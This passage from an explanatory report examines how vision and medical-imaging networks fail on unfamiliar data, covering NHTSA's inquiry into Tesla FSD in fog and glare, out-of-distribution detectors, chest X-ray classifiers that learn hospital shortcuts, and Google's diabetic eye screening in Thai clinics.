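To calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, investigators would need to know how often FSD drives into glare or fog and how often the alert comes in time. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labeling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The nine cases came from Tesla's own reports and from the press, and NHTSA lists no driver complaints as a basis for upgrading its investigation.

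Tesla has changed the system several times. It began developing an update to the degradation detection on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The agency is concerned about the updated version as well as the original.

In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The name suggests that the network receives raw sensor readings, which can preserve contrast that ordinary image processing discards, but these readings contain no useful information where the sensor has saturated. In March 2026 the agency still did not know which vehicles had the update.

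Another change, made in 2024, turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, such as too many false alarms, but a driver who is looking away from the screen will miss a silent alert. NHTSA asked for the reason in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2 with 24 numbered requests. It also asked Tesla for

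- the time between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognizing it, and the driver getting an alert;
- the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the threshold for an alarm;
- the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust;
- everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The agency considers that last document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

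Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including the one about the radar document. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no recall over visibility and no sign that the agency has closed the inquiry.

### How much warning a driver needs

A car traveling at speed v covers v × t while the driver reacts for t seconds, then v²/(2a) while braking at deceleration a. At 65 mph (29 meters per second), the car travels 44 meters during a 1.5-second reaction and another 60 meters under hard braking at 7 m/s². The driver therefore needs about 104 meters of warning to stop before a stationary obstacle. The table gives this distance for slower reactions and for a lower speed.

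| Reaction time | At 65 mph | At 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 104 m | 50 m |
| 3 seconds | 147 m | 76 m |
| 5 seconds | 206 m | 112 m |

At about 65 mph, a car is 29 meters from an obstacle one second before impact, and if the alert comes only then, even an attentive driver can't reach the brake in time. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 104 meters to about 149.

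Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 meters, so in most fog a driver could still stop after seeing an obstacle. At 100 meters of visibility, a driver going 65 mph has slightly too little distance to stop. At 50 meters, only a car going 40 mph or less can stop in time. Even if the cameras detected the obstacle as soon as it was visible, an alert would come too late for a faster car to stop, so the system has to respond to the fog itself before an obstacle appears.

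These figures assume a stationary obstacle. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 45 mph and the Tesla at 65, the driver needs only about 19 meters beyond a safe gap, because the distance needed depends on the difference in speed. Many late alerts in ordinary traffic therefore do no harm, and a system with a serious delay could go a long time without a crash.

The delay can be measured without waiting for crashes. Before 2021, Tesla had cars on the road with both radar and cameras. It could have used their recordings to measure how often the radar tracked a vehicle that the cameras had lost, and how long before each loss an alert would have come. Tesla could also put a soft dummy car in front of a low sun on a test track and record the distance at which the alert sounds. A few hundred runs would cost very little for a company of Tesla's size. Tesla may have done this already. The agency has asked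 for all its tests, but the results are not public.

Glare is the easiest of the three conditions to predict. The car can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place, and it has a map of the road ahead, so it could warn the driver a minute before turning into a low sun. Dust from a truck on a dirt shoulder appears without such warning. Fog is harder to predict than glare but easier than dust.

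A reaction time of 1.5 seconds also assumes that the driver is watching the road, as Tesla's manuals require. An attentive driver can see fog without an alert, but can't easily judge when it is too thick for the cameras, particularly after FSD has coped with fog many times before. NHTSA noted that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in.

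Some of Tesla's publicity made this misunderstanding more likely. NHTSA's letter lists 15 public statements, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", his qualified yes to an owner who asked about texting while driving, and a video he shared of a driver making espresso. Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, had also raised concerns in an earlier email to Tesla that the company was encouraging drowsy drivers to turn FSD on.

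A new display could make the problem worse. In November 2026 Tesla began giving some owners FSD version 15, which draws a realistic view of the street on the car's screen. Owners report that this view stays clear in thick fog, according to a post on a consumer site, *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况？* (极果, 2026). The post attributes this to a generative model that redraws the scene without the fog and fills in details the cameras missed. If so, the screen gives the driver no sign that the cameras' view is poor, and some of what it shows may be a guess.

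### How a system can flag a doubtful image

An out-of-distribution detector computes a score s(x) for each input x, with higher scores for more unusual inputs. Engineers choose a threshold t by running the detector on ordinary images they kept out of training. In use, the system raises an alarm whenever s(x) is greater than t.

The difficulty lies in choosing t. Suppose a detector scores the camera view once a second. Its scores for clear views follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for degraded views follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 3. This invented detector has an AUC of 0.98, which would look excellent in a paper. In a car it would offer these choices:

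| Degraded views flagged | False alarms per hour of clear driving |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 320 |
| 84% | 82 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 16% | 0.1 |

No driver would put up with 82 false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce them by requiring three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut the rate to about one in 24 hours of driving. But successive images resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller, and waiting for the third alarm takes two more seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels 58 meters. A detector with few false alarms can therefore still warn too late to be useful. This may be why NHTSA asked Tesla about thresholds, delays and false braking in the same letter.

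Engineers have several ways to compute the score. The one that needs the least computation uses the network's own output. If a network gives its best answer a probability of only 40%, the input is suspect. This method can't catch silent failures, which matter most, because the network's confidence doesn't drop when they occur. A common variant, the energy score, uses the raw numbers from which the network calculates its probabilities. It is often better at separating strange inputs from normal ones, but it still depends on the network's output.

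Other scores use the list of internal values, z, that the network computes for each image. Engineers record the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists over the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), measures how far a new image's values lie from the training mean, adjusted for how much each value normally varies. A simpler version measures the distance to the nearest few training images. Both methods can detect a change in the image only if it alters the network's internal values. A network trained to ignore brightness may compute similar values for a washed-out image and a normal one.

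Developers can also train several networks separately and use their disagreement as the score, which takes several times as much computation. The networks usually share their training data, though, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Another approach measures how strange an image is by training a generative model to estimate its probability, but these estimates can be badly wrong. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles have assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves.

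If engineers know which conditions are dangerous, such as fog, glare and dust, they can collect examples and train a network to recognize them. Tesla appears to have done this. In its letter, NHTSA names two versions of Tesla's detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for the training data and threshold of each. Such a detector is usually better at recognizing the conditions it was trained on than one designed to flag anything unusual, but it may miss others, such as smoke, if they were not in its training data.

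### Unusual images and wrong answers

All these scores except the last kind measure how unusual an input is. As Lohn noted, that does little to predict whether the output will be wrong. A good network will still detect a car painted like a zebra. It is more dangerous when a network gets a familiar input wrong. In the traffic-sign example of Hodge and colleagues, a detector that compares new images with the training data has a fair chance of flagging the sign that hardly appeared in training. But it can easily miss a sign that the network failed to learn for other reasons, because that sign resembles the training data.

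Glare may be an example of this. A fleet of millions of cars has certainly recorded the low sun many times, so images of a sunlit windshield may be entirely familiar to the network. They are dangerous because they lack information about what is behind the glare. If such images are familiar, domain shift is a poor description of the problem, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not flag them.

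A more useful measure would be how far ahead the car can reliably detect another vehicle at that moment. Engineers could compare this with the car's stopping distance. NHTSA asked Tesla for something close to it, the greatest distance at which FSD detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Estimating the distance live is hard because there may be no vehicle ahead to detect. The system can use lane markings and roadside posts instead. If it normally detects them at 150 meters but now detects them only within 60, that is a direct sign of poor visibility.

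Blocked lenses are an easier problem. *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that during a separate inquiry into Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked Tesla to its owner, the company issued updates that made the system less likely to miss a camera covered by snow or condensation. Snow stays on the lens, and a car moving slowly through a parking lot has time to check for it.

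### Handing over, slowing down or stopping

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide before deployment what the system should do immediately after each kind of alert. A clinic can reject a poor photograph and take another, as later happened with Google's eye-screening system in Thailand, but a car traveling at 65 mph has to act in the conditions it is already in.

Driver assistance normally hands control back to the driver. This needs no extra engineering and works if the driver is watching, but it works badly if the driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the scene, because a car at 65 mph covers 145 meters in that time. If the system also switches itself off when it raises the alarm, nothing controls the car until the driver takes over. NHTSA therefore asked how long FSD stays engaged after an alert, and whether it brakes or steers as it disengages.

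The car can slow down without relying on the driver. Slowing from 65 to 40 mph cuts the distance an attentive driver needs to stop from 104 meters to 50. Engineers can also set a lower threshold for slowing than for handing control to the driver, because an unnecessary drop of 10 mph is only a nuisance, unlike an unnecessary emergency stop, which is hazardous.

On the day it sent Tesla the 24 requests, NHTSA also closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low demonstrated hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). This is some evidence that Tesla could accept more false slowdowns in exchange for fewer misses, though sudden braking is riskier in dense fog than in clear air.

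Tesla seems to have moved in this direction. 试驾备忘录 reports that FSD version 15 adjusts its speed control in bad weather. Tesla also claims that version 15 requires 25 times fewer critical interventions by drivers, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gives no baseline. Even with a baseline, an average over all driving would reveal little about how the system performs in fog.

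An automated driving system must be able to stop by itself because it can't rely on a driver. Engineers call the state it aims for a minimal risk condition, usually a stop out of traffic. Fog makes this difficult. A car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle for drivers who can't see it, and a car that pulls over needs to detect the edge of the road and anything parked there. It can use a stored map, its last few seconds of clear images and any camera that isn't facing the sun, but all of these become less reliable the longer it drives. An early alarm is even more important for this maneuver than for a human driver. Slowing to a stop from 65 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 15 seconds and 211 meters.

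## Chest X-ray classifiers that fail at other hospitals

A network that reads one hospital's chest X-rays well may do much worse on another's, even when both sets look equally clear to a radiologist. The difference between the two sets can be much harder to see than fog in a camera image. Researchers can study such failures without deploying a network, because several hospitals have published collections of more than 100,000 chest X-rays.

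### A pneumonia detector at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. They knew of no earlier test of this for any network that reads X-rays. They used 158,323 images: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network of hospitals. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images as external validation for all three. The table gives each network's AUC on each set of test images.

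| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained on a single hospital's images scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower at the other hospital. Their drops at Indiana were small enough to be due to chance. The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but 0.815 at Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, it wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia at the two original hospitals and 77% at Indiana.

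Surprisingly, the network in the bottom row scored higher on the pooled images (0.931) than on either the NIH half (0.733) or the Mount Sinai half (0.805). At each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's images.

### How the hospital becomes a shortcut

The explanation is a large difference in pneumonia rates. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for such a program.

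In about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares in the pooled set, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the patient without it was at NIH. A network that can recognize the hospital can rank all of these pairs correctly without detecting pneumonia. This doesn't help a doctor at either hospital, because all of that doctor's patients are at the same one.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. It relied heavily on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. But cropping out the markers would not have hidden the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

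This shows that the clue was available, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. To test whether it did, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
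|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing which hospital an image came from didn't help the network, and it did about equally well on images from those hospitals and from outside. The more the rates differed, the better it scored on images from the training hospitals. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

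Training and using a network at a single hospital may not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

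The hospitals also differed in how their X-rays were labeled. Software labeled a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than NIH's or Indiana's. Zech and colleagues could not establish how much of the drop in performance came from labels, patients or equipment.

Anyone with the test results could still have discovered the inflated score in a few minutes, without new images, by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital.

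### COVID-19 detectors that read the markers

In 2020 many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had few images of infected patients, so they often took the infected patients' images from one source and the uninfected patients' images from another. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the diagnosis.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (a 2020 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors, training networks on each of two datasets and testing them on both. The first dataset combined 112,120 NIH images of uninfected patients with 408 images, mostly of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain and had 96,270 images of uninfected patients from one hospital and 1,596 images of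 infected patients from several.

Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Guessing would give 0.5, so they lost about half of their advantage over it. The AUC of networks trained on the Spanish dataset fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70, although that dataset had seemed safer because its images came from one region. The two patient groups in that dataset still differed in ways unrelated to the disease. For example, 58% of the infected patients' images were front-to-back views, compared with 5% of the others.

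The team checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals, so excessive complexity did not cause it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled as infected may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then edited images to find out what the networks relied on. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The network's estimated probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the estimate from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120, because infected patients in the training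 images tended to be positioned that way.

The networks had probably learned some real signs of disease too. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to redraw uninfected patients' X-rays as infected ones, it made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

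Each detector took about five hours to train on a single graphics card, and all the images were public. The developers of the original detectors could therefore have run the same external validation for very little money.

### Networks with equal test scores

Teams that published COVID-19 detectors often released instructions for building them rather than the trained networks. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that the same instructions can produce a range of models because training involves chance. Training usually starts from random weights, for instance, and uses the examples in random order.

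A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-back data from the training distribution P but work in different ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that these networks often behave differently on other data, so their losses on another distribution P* may be very different. The ordinary test can't choose between them because it measures only their performance on P.

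The clearest demonstration used everyday photos. The team trained 50 copies of one network, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. On the usual test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If these scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about half a point apart on the usual test and about 11 points apart on the pixelated one. A copy's rank on the usual test did little to predict its rank on the altered photos.

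Medical imaging networks showed the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test, but only 287 images came from that camera. Ten networks for skin conditions also differed in how well they did on different skin types, but chance could explain most of the differences.

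With the pooled pneumonia detector, using the shortcut raised the test score, so training favored it. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a network that uses the shortcut and one that doesn't can have the same test score, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. A hospital that validates a network and later receives a retrained version therefore can't assume that the old result still applies, even if the training data and the test score are unchanged.

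In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested them on all four. Two designs trained on images from a Boston hospital had AUCs of 0.872 and 0.875 there. On images from a Spanish hospital, the first scored 0.860 and the second 0.485, which is no better than guessing. The networks differed in design as well as by chance, so this isn't a pure case of underspecification, but no one could have predicted the difference from their Boston scores.

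Many of the drops in this study are much larger than those in 2018. Most of the networks trained in Boston scored close to 0.5 on images from Stanford, even though the same software had labeled both collections. Rafferty and Rajan trained each design only once per collection and discarded many images to balance the diagnoses, so part of the drop may come from their setup.

### Finding the failure before a hospital uses the network

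External validation is the most direct check because nobody has to guess the shortcut first. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a 2026 trial protocol, describes a pre-trial test of the software on 1,092 X-rays, 586 of which were read twice by specialists at a Brazilian hospital. The AUC ranged from 0.81 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), where the software missed 45% of cases, to 0.96 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). If a radiologist needs two minutes per image, reading all 1,092 once takes about 36 hours, so most hospitals could do a check like this.

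A hospital needs more X-rays to test a network on a rare disease than on a common one. With 39 pneumonia cases at Indiana, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled network's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many cases, or roughly 15,000 X-rays at Indiana's pneumonia rate of 1%. A hospital can reduce the work by searching old reports for likely cases, but the network is then tested mostly on cases that the hospital's radiologists recognized.

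External validation also misses shortcuts that work at both hospitals. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of the condition show one. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at new hospitals, so relying on either could make a network seem more accurate there than it is.

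Images from another hospital may also be easier to classify. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), every team scored higher on 79 images from an outside hospital than on 305 from the hospital that supplied the main test set. The outside set had a different mix of diseases, and the organizers warned against concluding that networks now work equally well everywhere.

Testing by patient subgroup can catch some of what external validation misses. Developers divide the test images by age, sex, scanner or department and calculate the error rate for each group. Comparing pneumothorax patients with and without chest tubes would expose a classifier that detects the tubes instead of the pneumothorax, but hospitals rarely record which images show tubes. Dividing the Spanish COVID-19 images by source would not have worked, because each source contained only infected or only uninfected patients, and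 calculating an AUC requires both.

The groups also become small quickly. Five age bands, two sexes, four scanners and three departments make 120 combinations. A test set of 1,200 images has an average of ten per group, and if developers test each group at the usual 5% significance level, about six will look unusual by chance.

Automatic searches look for groups of patients on which a classifier does poorly, without needing a predefined list of groups. A simple version marks each test image as right or wrong, then trains a decision tree to predict the errors from the patients' recorded characteristics. The tree might produce a rule such as "women over 70 with portable X-rays". In 2024, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, including scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, published a more elaborate method in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups on which an AI/machine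 learning model may underperform*. The method finds the subset of the test data, of a chosen size, on which the model does worst, then derives readable rules that describe those patients.

Such a search could have flagged Mount Sinai's emergency department if the data included the department and the network did worse there. It couldn't have found the reversed colors if nobody had recorded them. Some methods don't need such records because they group images by the network's internal values, but a person then has to work out what each group has in common. No search can find a group that is absent from the test data, so searching NIH images wouldn't show how the network performs on Indiana's. Because a search tries so many groups, developers need to confirm any poor result on fresh images.

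Developers can test for a suspected shortcut by altering images. If swapping a marker changes the diagnosis, the network relies on the marker, whatever the network's AUC. The developer has to suspect the marker first, but can look for candidates using heat maps of the regions that most influence the output. Edited images may also look unnatural, and the editing itself can change a network's output, which is why DeGrave's team compared the markers with random patches. The test doesn't give an error rate for any particular hospital, because that depends on how often the shortcut leads to a wrong diagnosis there.

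Developers can also check the training data for shortcuts before building a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks trained to separate infected from uninfected patients using only one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. They succeeded on a popular COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists but not on three collections assembled by medical professionals. This check can only detect shortcuts based on the properties tested, and combining two collections that pass it can still create a shortcut.

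### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. They usually leave its weights fixed and train a small classifier on the internal values it computes for each image. Pretraining on images from many hospitals might teach the model to ignore where an image came from.

Chest X-rays still contain clues to where they came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained ordinary networks to tell which of four public collections an X-ray belonged to, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best network was right 99.3% of the time with the top corners blacked out, 99.0% with only the heart and lungs visible, and 88.6% with only the outlines of organs. The outlines don't show the scanner's contrast or the image's compression, so the collections probably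 also differ in how patients stood and who they were.

Pretrained models for other kinds of medical images also keep much of the information about where an image came from. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports failures across datasets in models for brain scans, and notes that all ten models for pathology slides in an earlier study strongly encoded which medical center a slide came from.

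*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that a classifier can identify the site of a brain scan from a model's internal values even before pretraining, because the differences between sites are so large that almost any processing preserves them. The earlier results therefore don't show that pretraining taught the models to recognize hospitals. A model that encodes the hospital also may not use it for a diagnosis. That depends on the small classifier and on whether the hospital predicted the disease in its training data.

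Removing information about the hospital has not reliably helped. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, pretrained a small network on unlabeled X-rays from NIH and Stanford, then trained a pneumonia classifier on it with NIH labels. Its AUC on a third collection was 0.780, compared with 0.674 for a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They then penalized the network during pretraining for revealing the hospital. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two hospitals apart fell from 98.9% to 85.0%, but the pneumonia AUC also fell, to an average of 0.724, and varied widely over three training runs. The third collection is a weak test of performance at a new hospital, because its organizers took the images from NIH's collection and had radiologists relabel them.

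Removing one known shortcut may work better. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia detector to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and its accuracy at an outside hospital improved. The direction gives information about pneumonia only because different patients get different views. Training a detector to ignore the hospital is harder, because images from a hospital with sicker patients also differ for medical reasons.

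It is less clear whether large chest X-ray models stay accurate at other hospitals. Shin and Marshall (2025), in *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets*, compared two of them on images from Boston and NIH and found that one had "strong cross-dataset stability". That would be good evidence for using the model at new hospitals only if the same small classifier worked on both collections without retraining. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review of radiology systems more generally, found that all six models it covered did somewhat worse on outside data. The drop was often largest in specificity, which means more false alarms.

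### Correcting gaps between patient groups

When a subgroup test shows that a network misses more cases in women than in men, the developer can try to close the gap, for example by giving errors on women more weight in training or by setting a separate threshold for them. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such corrections still work at other hospitals, using chest X-ray collections from several countries. Corrections that closed the gaps on data like the training data often failed on data from elsewhere. Networks whose internal values revealed less about patients' age, sex or race tended to be fairer at new hospitals. However, *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) cautions, citing earlier work, that reducing this information doesn't guarantee fairness there.

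Correcting a network's error rates with separate thresholds for men and women can fail at another hospital. Suppose the network's scores for ill patients follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the thresholds so that it misses 10% of ill men and 10% of ill women. If another hospital's scanner lowers women's scores by half a standard deviation and leaves men's unchanged, the network will miss 22% of ill women there, but still 10% of ill men. In practice, thresholds set on one hospital's images do work poorly on another's. One of Rafferty and Rajan's networks had a specificity of 79% on images from Stanford, which they had used to set its thresholds, and 32% on images from Boston.

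A hospital can instead retrain the network on its own patients. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of chest X-rays in Thailand, notes that its team had earlier closed much of the accuracy gap this way. But retraining produces a different network, so the hospital has to repeat the subgroup tests, with enough ill patients in each group to detect a gap.

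## Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

The chest X-ray networks gave confident answers on images they handled badly. Google's network for diabetic eye disease guarded against this by rating the quality of each photograph and refusing to grade the poor ones. In Thai clinics, these refusals caused problems of their own.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy. In its most advanced form, about half of untreated eyes go blind within five years. Laser treatment and injections greatly reduce that risk if doctors find the disease in time, which often means before the patient notices symptoms. In a screening program, a nurse photographs the retina, and a trained reader checks the photograph for leaking or blocked vessels.

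Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 eye doctors, half of them in Bangkok. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that most patients live 100 kilometers or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. The health ministry wanted to screen at least 60% of patients but reached fewer than half each year, partly because too few people were trained to read the eye photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to a specialist in batches covering several weeks and got the results one or two weeks later. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

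### Accuracy on collected photographs

Google published its first results in 2016. It had trained the network on more than 128,000 retinal photographs, and on two separate test sets the network's sensitivity was above 96% and its specificity above 93% (*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, 2026).

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, a team from Google and Thai hospitals, then ran an external validation on archived photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 Thai health regions, taken with several makes of camera. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%. The local staff who normally read the photographs had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 98%. The software had thus passed a large external validation on the country's own patients, a test that most developers of chest X-ray networks had not run.

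The figures have two weaknesses. Specialists rechecked mainly the photographs on which the software and the local readers disagreed, so errors that both made could go unnoticed. When the team corrected for this, the software's sensitivity fell to 86% and the readers' to 61%. The team also left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs, or 15%, because the software, the local reader or both considered them ungradable. The team warned that leaving them out may have inflated the accuracy.

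The team had expected some ungradable photographs. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, allowed for 20% ungradable images when it calculated how many patients the study needed. It appeared in October 2018, two months before the software went into Thai clinics. So Google had a fair idea of how often its software would reject a photograph. But the figure came from an archive, and the study did not measure how often rejections would happen in a working clinic or what burden they would place on patients.

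### What happened in the clinics

Beede's team visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. A separate study measured the software's accuracy during the same period, with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. The camera looks through the pupil, which opens wide in a dark room but narrows in a bright one unless the nurse uses eye drops. A narrow pupil can leave dark areas in the photograph that hide signs of disease. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede adds that lighting varied from clinic to clinic, so the software could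 work well in one and reject many photographs in another.

The cameras in the Thai program also vary, from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. Handheld models are harder to keep steady, and *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the share of gradable images when field workers use them without eye drops.

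Slow internet connections caused a different kind of failure, which testing the neural network on stored photographs could not have revealed. The software ran on remote servers, so nurses had to upload each photograph and wait. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

If the system refused a patient's photograph, the study's rules required the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That is a considerable burden for someone who has no car or loses a day's pay. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a refused photograph showed a healthy eye, and they spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the travel. This may have biased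 the study, since the patients they discouraged were probably those who lived farthest away.

The software also let nurses who found disease refer the patient at once instead of waiting for an email. Several nurses said doctors dismissed their readings, and these nurses hoped to back up their readings with the software's results. Beede said one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

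When the software refused a photograph, it had detected poor quality and reported it rather than failing silently. Engineers want this kind of live warning from methods for flagging unusual inputs. Accepting poor photographs can be worse than refusing them. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study from India, describes another system that accepted 99.5% of images, although human readers found 7.3% of eyes ungradable. A nurse using that system would have fewer complaints, but some of its "healthy" results would be for eyes that nobody could have judged from the photograph.

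### What refusals cost

Suppose a screening program sees 1,000 patients, the software refuses 20% of them, and every refused patient is referred. In the 2019 Thai study, about 12% of the photographs showed moderate or worse retinopathy, the threshold for referral. The table assumes that the disease is as common among refused patients as among the others, and that the software has the same sensitivity (97%) and specificity (96%) as in that study.

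| Reason for referral | Patients referred | Of whom have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects disease correctly | 93 | 93 |
| False alarm | 28 | 0 |
| Photograph refused | 200 | 24 |
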